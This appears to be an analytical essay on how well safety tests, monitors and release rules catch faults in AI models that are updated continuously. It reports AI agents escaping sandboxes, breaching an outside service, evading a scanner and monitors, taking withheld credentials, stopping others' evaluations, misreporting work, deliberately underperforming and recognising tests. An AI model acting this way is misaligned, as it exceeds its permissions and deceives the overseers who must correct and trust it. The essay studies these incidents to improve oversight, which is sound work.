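All of this reading takes computing power. In August OpenAI said it used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference means running a model to produce output, not adjusting its weights). The figure varies a good deal between kinds of work. It also isn't 20% of the company's total computing, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of that total it monitors. If the monitored work took up half of a company's computing (another invented figure), the monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

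The response is quick by human standards, but it comes after the model has acted. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. Under the pause rule, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. So an hour could pass before anyone orders a stop, and that hour starts only once the monitor has read the relevant turn. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for frontier runs, which would limit how long a model could work before the monitor reads what it has done.

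When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, its new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, Business Today reports. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as saying it believes its staff would have had time to step in. OpenAI also reports that the monitors were running live during the September escape and flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

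The September result is more convincing than the replay, because nobody knew in advance what the monitors would have to find. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, notes that no independent validation has appeared. During its investigation, OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitoring better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the current system includes those improvements, the replay was an easy test. Outside analysts from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's safety systems more generally for three weeks and found weaknesses, according to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина.

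An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated it found the message board, but the test continued. OpenAI's pause rule is meant to change what happens after an alert, but replaying old recordings can't show whether people will follow the rule.

Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. It relies partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better able than GPT-6 Astra to evade this kind of monitoring in some tests. He thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they have access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. But he doesn't accept either monitoring or patching faults one by one as a lasting solution.

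### What continuous training adds

None of these incidents depended on continuous training. The July attack arose from ordinary training runs and a test, the September escape happened in a training run, and Anthropic developed Mythos Preview much like any other separate model. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence that both approaches are unsafe than that one is riskier than the other.

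A company's risk of a serious escape during training depends mainly on how much RL it does. Suppose each week of training carries a 0.1% chance of a serious escape. A company that trains all year then has a 5.1% chance of at least one, compared with 4.7% for a company that makes six separate models, each with an eight-week run. Large developers release new flagships every month or two, so some of them may already have an RL run in progress most of the time.

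A separate training run ends, so its developer can review the records before starting another, and can go back to a model from before the run if something went wrong. Continuous training has no such break unless the company schedules one, and a bad habit that grows during training has no obvious point at which to stop. OpenAI saw out-of-bounds behaviour become more common over part of one run. That is a reason to worry about a much longer run, though it doesn't establish that the rise would have continued. Separate releases don't always provide a clean break either, since a company may build each model on the one before.

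Continuous training also puts the results of training into use sooner. On 12 May, one agent left the first note for others. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in 69 days later. Because the model was a research prototype, OpenAI could quarantine its weights before it became a product. If the company had been updating a product every week from the same line of weights, about ten versions trained during that period could have gone into use before OpenAI made the connection, unless tests of each version had caught the problem. If monitoring reliably cuts the delay in detection from weeks to minutes, as OpenAI's results suggest it might, most of this disadvantage disappears.

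A model that learns from its real work is also harder to isolate. OpenAI can cut its training runs off from the internet, but a coding agent that learns from what happens in customers' projects can't do all of its learning in a sealed environment.

On the other hand, this kind of training could let the company approve a model before it acts. The company could record the approved version's work, adjust a copy of the weights using that record alone, and test the copy in isolation before it did any work for customers. Untested weights would then act only inside the tests, which conventional RL can't guarantee. But each version would learn from its predecessor's attempts rather than its own, and the model could learn only as fast as the company approved new versions. To match Cursor's fastest pace, the company would have to finish the tests in about five hours. If they took two weeks, it could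 approve 26 versions a year.

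## Whether small changes can be caught across many checkpoints

One night of training may change a model too little for any practical test to detect. But changes in the same direction add up, and testers can detect the total by comparing checkpoints that are far enough apart. Having hundreds of checkpoints makes detection easier in some ways and harder in others.

### An invented example of slow drift

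Suppose a coding agent sometimes claims to have finished work that it hasn't. It does this in 1.0% of its answers at first, and continued training raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points a day, to 2.5% after a month and about 19% after a year. The company runs 2,000 tests on each day's checkpoint. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any fault that grows slowly.

On average, the first checkpoint makes 20 false reports in its 2,000 runs and the next makes 21. Luck alone moves the count by much more than one. The standard error (SE) measures how far the difference between two test results typically strays from the true difference by chance:

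SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of the two versions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. For rates of 1.00% and 1.05%, with 2,000 runs each, the standard error is about 0.32 percentage points, so the true change of 0.05 points is only 0.16 standard errors. Testers conventionally call a difference significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. That would happen 5% of the time with no change and 5.3% of the time with this much drift, so the test is almost useless for detecting a change this small.

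More runs would help, but the company would need a great many. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level (statisticians call this 80% power), each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

runs. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. For one day's change, n is about 636,000. Because the formula divides by the square of d, waiting for a larger difference saves a lot of work. Comparing versions a week apart takes about 15,000 runs each.

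This is why a fixed reference matters. If the company compares every checkpoint with the original 1.0% version, using 2,000 runs for each, the expected difference on day 14 is 0.70 percentage points, just short of the 0.71 needed for significance. On day 15 it is 0.75 points and the threshold is 0.72. The drift has about an even chance of triggering an alarm that day, and the chance reaches 80% on day 22. Because the reference never changes, the company can also test it once with many more runs. With 200,000 runs on the reference and still 2,000 on each new version, the expected difference passes the threshold on day 11.

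A developer that released a new model every 60 days would see the whole change at once. The rate of false reports would have risen from 1% to 4%, an increase of about six standard errors, and the developer could reject the model before anyone used it. Under daily updates, users would receive slightly worse versions for two or three weeks before an alarm was likely. This is a disadvantage of continuous training, but a small one here, because the rate would have risen by only about one percentage point by then.

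### False alarms

Testing every day also produces false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 365 tests a year would give about 18 false alarms even if the model never changed. Roughly half of these would look like improvements. False alarms may also come in clusters, because if the reference scored unusually well by chance in its own 2,000 runs, later versions would keep looking worse. Staff have to investigate each alarm or hold back a good version, and after enough false alarms they may stop taking them seriously.

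The usual way to limit false alarms is to require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate for each test by 365 keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%, but raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.81 standard errors. The drifting model's expected difference then doesn't reach the threshold until about day 32, when 2.6% of its answers contain false reports.

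The company can avoid most of that delay by pooling its tests. Seven daily checkpoints provide 14,000 runs a week. If the company also tests the reference 14,000 times a week and compares the two weekly, it corrects for only 52 comparisons a year, which puts the threshold at about 3.30 standard errors. The first week's average is 1.6 standard errors above the reference and the second week's is 4.1, so an alarm on day 14 is likely. The company does no more testing per day and keeps the same 5% limit on false alarms for the year, but it probably catches the drift in less than half the time. A weekly average would dilute a fault that appeared suddenly on the last day, so the company would still need a daily check for large jumps.

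Testers can therefore detect slow drift with a reasonable number of runs if they have thought to measure the behaviour and can tell a false report from a true one. The formulas also assume that the runs are independent and resemble real work. A model that recognised the tests could avoid making false reports during them, and extra runs wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Resubmission and shared blind spots

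Suppose instead that a gate catches 95% of bad checkpoints, and that something in the training keeps producing bad ones. The developer submits one, and when it fails, submits the next. The chance that at least one passes within k independent tries is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 5% for one try and 40% for ten. Even a company that took two weeks over each approval, and so submitted 26 versions a year, would have a 74% chance of approving a bad one within the year.

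Repeated testing increases the chance of catching a fault that is present in every version. If each test independently has a 5% chance of missing the fault, three tests will all miss it about once in 8,000 cases, and ten tests about once in ten trillion.

Which effect matters more depends on what the company does after a failure. If the version in use has the same fault but passed by luck, it stays in use while the company rejects one successor after another. To benefit from the extra tests, the company has to re-examine the version in use whenever a successor fails, and withdraw it if it has the same fault.

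Tests of successive checkpoints are rarely independent, however. They often use the same questions, automated graders and simulated workplace. Suppose the gate misses 5% of faults, 3% because none of its tests can detect them and 2% by chance. Ten rounds of testing would catch almost all of the faults missed by chance, but would still miss the other 3%. A different kind of test might catch some of those, but an eleventh round of the same tests wouldn't.

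The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, commits companies that sign the code to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It also suggests repeating an evaluation under different conditions and in different environments as one way to show that the result is accurate. Both practices make a shared blind spot less likely, though open-ended testing by people is hard to fit into a nightly schedule.

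### Retraining a model that failed

If a version fails a test and developers train the fault away, the model can pass the next test either because it has stopped making false reports or because it has stopped making them only in situations like those in the test. Both changes raise its score equally, so training may produce either.

Suppose that of 100 attempts to repair faulty models, 60 succeed completely, 20 remove the fault only in the cases the test covers, and 20 change nothing. The gate still catches 95% of the unchanged models, so it passes 81 versions: the 60 good ones, the 20 with a narrow repair, and 1 unchanged one by luck. About a quarter of the approved versions are still faulty, and the gate has caught only 19 of the 40 faulty models, even though the test is the same. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often a repair is narrow.

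All of this can happen without the model deliberately deceiving anyone. Training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify, and the European Commission lists this among the limitations that companies might have to report about their safety measures. Signatories also agree not to train on independent evaluators' tests without permission.

Keeping some tests out of training helps, but they still lose value with use. If a company trains ten candidates and keeps the one that does best on a private test, it has selected a model for passing that test without training on it. A company that chooses this way once a year uses up its private tests slowly, but one that chooses every night would need a steady supply of new ones. This is one of the clearer ways continuous training could weaken testing that works well enough for separate releases.

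OpenAI's experience with tests built from real incidents suggests that retraining can also fix a problem generally. A developer can check whether it has by writing new tests after the retraining, preferably with people who didn't see the old ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has released an incremental update that passed its tests but that it then had to withdraw. GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in less than a year. The April 2025 version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

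OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, and none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy.

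OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, and some of them warned that this one felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose among versions of ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidates, and OpenAI narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

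The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, testers had identified the fault before launch, and OpenAI gave their judgement too little weight when it decided to release the model.

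Users' feedback also contributed to both the fault and the favourable A/B result. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test also counted users' ratings and preferences. If people like flattery, training on their ratings encourages it, and a test based on those ratings then favours the more flattering model. A larger A/B test would probably have favoured HH just as strongly, with more statistical confidence.

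Checking each small change separately would not have been enough either. OpenAI often tests adjustments to the training process one at a time and then combines them. In this update, the changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but did not have a test for sycophancy.

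OpenAI withdrew the update fairly quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effects. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, which supports the view that small updates are easy to undo.

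But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI went back to, GG, released in late March, was also sycophantic. GG had made gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose by going back further. If a fault has built up over several updates, going back far enough to remove it means giving up the progress from all of them. GG would also have been a poor fixed reference, because a new version could have flattered users just as much as GG did without appearing to get worse.

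GPT-4o was not being trained continuously in the way *AI 2027* describes, and a conventional new model with the same fault could have passed the same tests. The episode is still somewhat relevant to the comparison, because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. A company that releases hundreds of updates a year will probably consider nearly all of them subtle.

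Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that problems with personality, deception or reliability could block a launch, even on the basis of staff's impressions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that a model's conduct now carries more weight in OpenAI's decisions.

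### Which updates require a full assessment

No company can give every nightly version its most thorough assessment, so developers need a rule for when an update requires one. Their rules depend mostly on what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, along with any agent, even an internal one, that substantially extends what its models can do. The framework covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A fine-tuned version of a model that fell below the "High" risk threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures. OpenAI planned to handle more frequent releases with automated tests and deeper investigations from time to time.

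METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies includes several similar rules. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Amazon reassesses a model before a major update that could meaningfully improve its capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

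A long run of small updates could avoid such triggers if the company compared each update only with the one before. A rule can prevent this by requiring comparison with an older version. Under version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic compared each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, and required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute. If effective compute grew by 1% a day, a new assessment would be due after 140 days.

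Even then, the false reports in the invented example would never trigger a rule based on capability alone. A deadline would at least prompt an assessment. Anthropic's old policy also called for a comprehensive assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, and Microsoft's requires at least a preliminary one every six months. Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims for quarterly assessments, or earlier if performance has risen sixfold. In the example, the agent's rate of false reports would have risen from 1% to about 5.5% after three months, or 10% after six. An assessment would find the increase only if it measured honesty as well as capability.

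The EU Code is better suited to detecting value drift. Signatories must fully assess a model before putting it on the market, and again if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety has been "materially undermined". One of the European Commission's examples is a material change in the model's propensities (what it tends to do), including a change caused by further training. If a deliberate change to the model gives a company such grounds, it must complete the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

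For their most capable models, companies must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) haven't changed since the last report, so all changes since then are counted together. They can also skip it if a more capable model will be on the market within a month. Some large developers now release flagship models about that often, so they could use this exemption regularly, but each new model needs its own full assessment.

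OpenAI's summary of how it follows the Code is looser. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its report, and regards an update as unnecessary if the model's *capabilities* have not *materially* changed, with no mention of propensities. Taken literally, that would exempt the agent whose rate of false reports was growing. But OpenAI also promises an update whenever it has reasonable grounds to think its basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, which could cover the same agent if someone had noticed the change.

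The Code also limits which models can serve as a reference. Companies can claim some exemptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, but the reference must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published. Yesterday's lightly tested checkpoint therefore doesn't qualify. Accepting models because they were already on the market is less reassuring, since GG, the sycophantic version from March 2025, would meet that condition, though a reference model must meet other conditions too.

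So a series of small updates could stay below the Code's trigger mainly by going unnoticed. Between full assessments, companies use lighter tests, such as automated ones, to decide whether to look more closely. The Code lists large enough samples and measures of statistical power as ways to show that an evaluation is accurate, but the lighter tests don't have to meet its detailed standards for evaluations. A company could test each checkpoint 2,000 times, compare the results with the previous day's and find no grounds for a full assessment, even if false reports rose slightly every night.

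## What tests before internal deployment have caught and missed

In February 2026, Anthropic tried something close to a checkpoint gate before internal deployment. With earlier models, it had let staff use a saved version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could then run as coding agents inside Anthropic's systems. Claude Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic held it back for a day of testing first, in case a misaligned model acted against the company from the inside.

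### One day of testing

For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model as an agent. Staff who work on alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a network's inner workings) ran about a dozen quick lines of testing in parallel. One was an automated behavioural audit, in which another model invents situations and plays the user to try to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model grades the result. The team also ran the audit while suppressing the tested model's internal signs of recognising a test. To make the testing closer to real work, they replayed a week of prompts that staff had given to coding agents.

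Other tests checked how well the model could evade safeguards, whether it did badly on purpose in tests of dangerous skills, and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down. The team reviewed the model's recent behaviour in RL. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or the root cryptographic keys that other protections depend on.

The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before the company lifted the block.

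The tests did find some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could also reason more without writing anything down, which made it more plausible that a model could plan something bad without leaving a readable trace. It misrepresented its work too, inventing steps or data and knowingly submitting incorrect proofs for hard mathematics problems. Anthropic thought this was harder, but still possible, to spot in a more competent model.

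Later tests supported the warning about hidden tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed secret side tasks undetected about 3.8% of the time on the SHADE-Arena test, even when it wrote out long reasoning. Earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time.

### What happened when staff used the model

Staff began using the model on 24 February. Anthropic later observed "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved versions earlier than the final one.

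One employee asked an early version to prepare code-related material, and the model published it on the open web. When a researcher asked it to stop an evaluation that was no longer producing useful results, it stopped every similar evaluation, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In several cases it obtained credentials the company had deliberately kept from it.

More rarely, the model hid what it had done. One early version came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method its instructions prohibited, then reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. When staff asked early versions to look for security flaws in software, the models occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as discoveries, though only inside a sandbox.

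Anthropic's automated monitor flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000. It found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none by the final version. The monitor may miss some cases, so the true rates could be higher. Even at rates this low, a model that does enough work will produce incidents regularly.

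Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden aim. But the company acknowledges that the 24-hour test missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in later monitored use. Anthropic didn't know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them.

### Why the test missed the worst behaviour

The serious incidents tended to happen in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate in the automated audit. The worst behaviour was also rare. If a model does something bad once in 10,000 sessions, then 2,300 ordinary sessions (the number in Anthropic's standard audit) have a 21% chance of including at least one case. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 sessions, or about 3 million if the behaviour occurs once in a million sessions. An audit designed to provoke bad behaviour should need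 fewer, but only if its scenarios resemble the situations in which the behaviour occurs.

Restricting the model to a small group protected the company, but it also limited the variety of work that testers saw. The team had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on blatant failures. Anthropic later concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier version to find problems with the tests. It plans to run more tests inside the software its agents actually use.

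Better tests of conduct would still have missed part of the risk from Mythos Preview. Whenever Anthropic measured the model's tendencies alone, every version that staff had used appeared safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still thinks Mythos Preview was riskier, because it could do more damage and because people gave it more access and watched it less. It compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because they hire the expert for harder climbs.

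If a new version acts recklessly half as often per task, but staff give it four times as many tasks, they will see twice as many reckless acts. A checkpoint gate that rejected only versions that behaved worse would have let Mythos Preview through, even if every version was compared with the same old model. To catch this kind of risk, the gate's decision must also depend on what the company plans to let the model do.

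### Later versions

Anthropic describes the 24-hour hold as a test of the first version it could deploy. Training continued while staff used the model, and Anthropic changed the training several times in response to incidents. It added RL tasks that tempted the model to exceed its permissions, destroy things while tidying up, or do more than the user wanted, and penalised it for doing so. Some tasks began after the bad action had happened, so that the model would learn to admit it and avoid making things worse. Anthropic made these tasks unlike its tests and didn't try to recreate the situations where the incidents had occurred. If the model then behaved better in those situations, it had probably learned something general.

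For some weeks, staff used successive versions of Mythos Preview while it was still being trained, which came close to continuous training. The versions improved, and Anthropic hasn't seen the final one misbehave as severely as earlier ones, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. This supports the view that frequent updates can reduce risk, since a company that had frozen the February version would have kept its faults. But further training could also have made the model worse, and tests in February couldn't assess the later weights. Anthropic kept testing during training, though partly with the same kind of audit that had failed to reveal how serious the problem was.

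Anthropic promised to repeat the 24-hour test for future models. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the new test an important detail that others had overlooked. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (one model with two levels of safeguards) has no separate section on such a test, so it is unclear whether the company ran one and, if so, how long it lasted and what it found.

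Some of the shortcomings Anthropic describes in that card do resemble February's warning about misrepresented work. Mythos 5 claimed to have tested something end to end when it hadn't, and it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic judged the model slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview but still rated the overall alignment risk as very low, and it released the Fable version to the public. A gate that required every new model to be at least as aligned as Mythos Preview would have stopped Mythos 5.

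Anthropic then reported that Claude Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on its automated audit and was its most aligned model to date by that measure. The company still rated the model's alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. As with Mythos Preview, a better score for conduct didn't mean the model posed less risk than older ones.

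### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's tests before limited internal use also missed some of the faults in its long-running model. The model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, split up an authentication token to get past a scanner.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then followed the contest's instructions. Earlier models had given up at the sandbox, so testing it with one of them would have suggested that it was secure.

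OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A short test would be unlikely to reveal this kind of fault, however often testers ran it.

The monitor that OpenAI added after pausing access can halt a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. In replays, the new safeguards still missed some actions that OpenAI judged low-severity. In one case, the model connected without good reason to other machines assigned to its user, and tried but failed to reach some belonging to other employees. In another, it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The replays couldn't reproduce the original events exactly, so they give only a rough idea of how much the safeguards had improved.

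On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since it restored limited access several weeks earlier. That same day, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in happened in a test that OpenAI wasn't monitoring, so the statement may well be true of monitored internal use. The break-in still shows that a good record in one setting can be weak evidence about another.

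### Evaluation awareness

Test results can also mislead if the model recognises the test. Sometimes a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, and testers can search for such remarks. Anthropic looked for suspicions that Mythos Preview didn't write down, using a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short English descriptions.

In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace, and the user asked it to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation as if the request were real. But the tool's description of the model's internal activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context".

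Anthropic reports that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Each transcript is one conversation, and a single audit session can contain dozens. The share is different when counted by reply or by session. Of the model's individual replies, 7.6% showed awareness of some kind and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Most full sessions contained at least some awareness, perhaps partly because certain sessions ended with an open discussion of the test.

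In ordinary internal use, Anthropic found unspoken suspicion of being tested in only 7 of about 2,700 replies (0.3%). The model could therefore tell tests from everyday work to some extent, though Anthropic cautions that the model might suspect a test more often in real work with higher stakes.

This matters only if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In an experiment on an early version, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests, while deception and power-seeking changed little. So the ordinary results probably made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. Even with the signals suppressed, it behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that this technique would reliably expose a model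 that behaved well only because it recognised a test.

The company also found that in one test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good submissions and chose to hand in a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

Anthropic found that evaluation awareness was again significant in Mythos 5 and that the model didn't always put it into words. It also found that the model's awareness of how its work would be graded increased during training and was lower in deployment. If that kind of awareness keeps rising with further training, a continuously trained model could become steadily harder to test. One training run isn't enough to establish that this would happen, and a separate model with the same amount of training might be equally aware.

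Anthropic addresses evaluation awareness mainly with evidence from real internal use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But everyday work rarely includes the extreme situations that an audit can stage.

### Doubts about the assessments themselves

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, questions whether Anthropic's assessments measure what the company thinks they measure. It argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that monitors which read a model's written reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write. It also objects that most of the evaluator models belong to the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

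Anthropic had partly addressed the last objection in its work on Mythos Preview. It ran the audit with two different models as investigators and found the same overall trends with both. Its staff also spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random, and did not find many important cases that the graders had missed. The human reading is stronger evidence than the comparison of investigators, because both investigators were Claude models.

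The worry about written reasoning is harder to dismiss because a technical error let the code that scored Mythos Preview see the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes. This might have taught the model to leave some things out of its reasoning, though Anthropic doesn't know how much effect it had. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so releasing the models separately didn't keep it from affecting all three.

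Anthropic also tests its auditing methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods succeeded in the first three exercises and failed in the fourth. The fourth model put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, so a checkpoint gate that tested the weights only with an empty memory would have passed it every time. The auditors missed the problem, but Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour, and its tools for checking RL data flagged the examples used to train the model. Anthropic says its present internal use wouldn't trigger the behaviour, but a new tool could change that.

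### What frequent updates would make worse

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model were both distinct new models. Their testers struggled mainly because the tests were shorter and simpler than real work and because the worst behaviour was rare. Keeping either model's weights fixed for a year would not have solved either problem.

Frequent updates would leave less time to deal with the faults that tests find. A 24-hour test fits into a weekly schedule, but it would leave a company that updates every day no time to spare. Finding the cause of a fault takes much longer. After some Claude models resorted to blackmail in certain situations, Anthropic needed several months to develop a remedy because it wanted to understand the cause before changing the training. A company that updated weekly would deploy a dozen or more versions in that time, and would be under more pressure to settle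 for a quick patch.

Test results would also go out of date sooner under continuous training. Anthropic warns that its assessment of Mythos Preview doesn't automatically extend even to similar later models, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. It expects to redo the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change its conclusions. With continuous training, someone would have to decide every night whether that day's training could plausibly have changed them.

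A model's record in use is better evidence about its successor when the two are very similar. Anthropic treats the good record of its earlier models as some evidence about each new one, but gave this less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was unusually large. Versions of a continuously trained model a day apart would usually differ far less.

How quickly a rare fault shows up in use depends on whether it persists from one version to the next. Suppose staff run 100,000 sessions a day, and a fault appears once in a million sessions. The fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a version used for 30 days, but about a 10% chance in a version replaced after one day. If the next 29 versions share the fault, the chance over the month is still 95%. But if the fault comes and goes, the company may learn of an incident only after it has replaced the version that caused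 it, and must then work out whether the current version would do the same.

When a company introduces a new model under a new name, managers have an obvious occasion to review what it may access. With nightly updates, a far more capable version could keep the access staff gave a weaker one, unless the company reviews permissions on a schedule.

### Limited use as part of the gate

Developers don't regard these cases simply as failures of testing. OpenAI argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so a developer has to combine tests with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. On this reading, limited use is one of the checks a model must pass before more people get access, and it worked when OpenAI withdrew the model before expanding access. Anthropic likewise thinks its day of testing was worthwhile, even though it learned more from monitored use.

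This is a good defence when the damage is small and reversible. OpenAI quickly closed its model's submission to the public contest, but other entrants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 built on it when another company tested that model on the same contest. No harm came of this, but a rollback couldn't have undone the spread of the method, and it couldn't undo the spread of stolen weights.

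The trial also has to be limited in practice. OpenAI allowed only limited, monitored use of its long-running model. Anthropic moved Mythos Preview from a small testing group to widespread internal use after a single day, and staff often gave it more access and less supervision than they had given earlier models because it seemed so reliable. Its worst behaviour appeared after this wider rollout.

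A trial also can't catch a misaligned model that does nothing noticeably wrong for many months, whether the model is trained continuously or released separately. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle do this to avoid being caught. The company thinks this very unlikely in models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would expect to have seen less careful failures first.

Long trials, like slow tests, limit how often a company can update. If each version needs four weeks of limited use, the company could still approve one a week by running four trials at once, each with its own group of users. But if it split the same users among the four trials, each version would do only a quarter as much work before approval, and the company would be much more likely to miss a rare fault in just one of them.

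## Whether developers would keep the checks under competition

A developer with a good test may still not use it, because testing takes time and a rival that skips it gains that time. The most capable model is the most useful one for research, so holding it back also delays whatever it would have helped to build. Managers may therefore shorten the test, accept a doubtful result, or let staff use the model before testing is finished.

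This can happen even in a company that takes safety seriously, because it can't see what its rivals are doing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. If managers assume that rivals are cutting back on checks, they have a reason to do the same, even if they are wrong about the rivals. The more time and money a check takes, the stronger that reason is.

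### The cost of a one-day test

In *AI 2027*, the other companies start out three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Suppose OpenBrain stopped training after each day's update and spent a day testing the new version. Each day of training would then take two days. If all its progress came from this training, OpenBrain would move at half speed while an untested rival kept going at full speed, so the rival would catch up by one day in every two. If a company trains for t days and then stops for g days to test, a lead of L months lasts

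L × (t + g) / g

months before the rival draws level.

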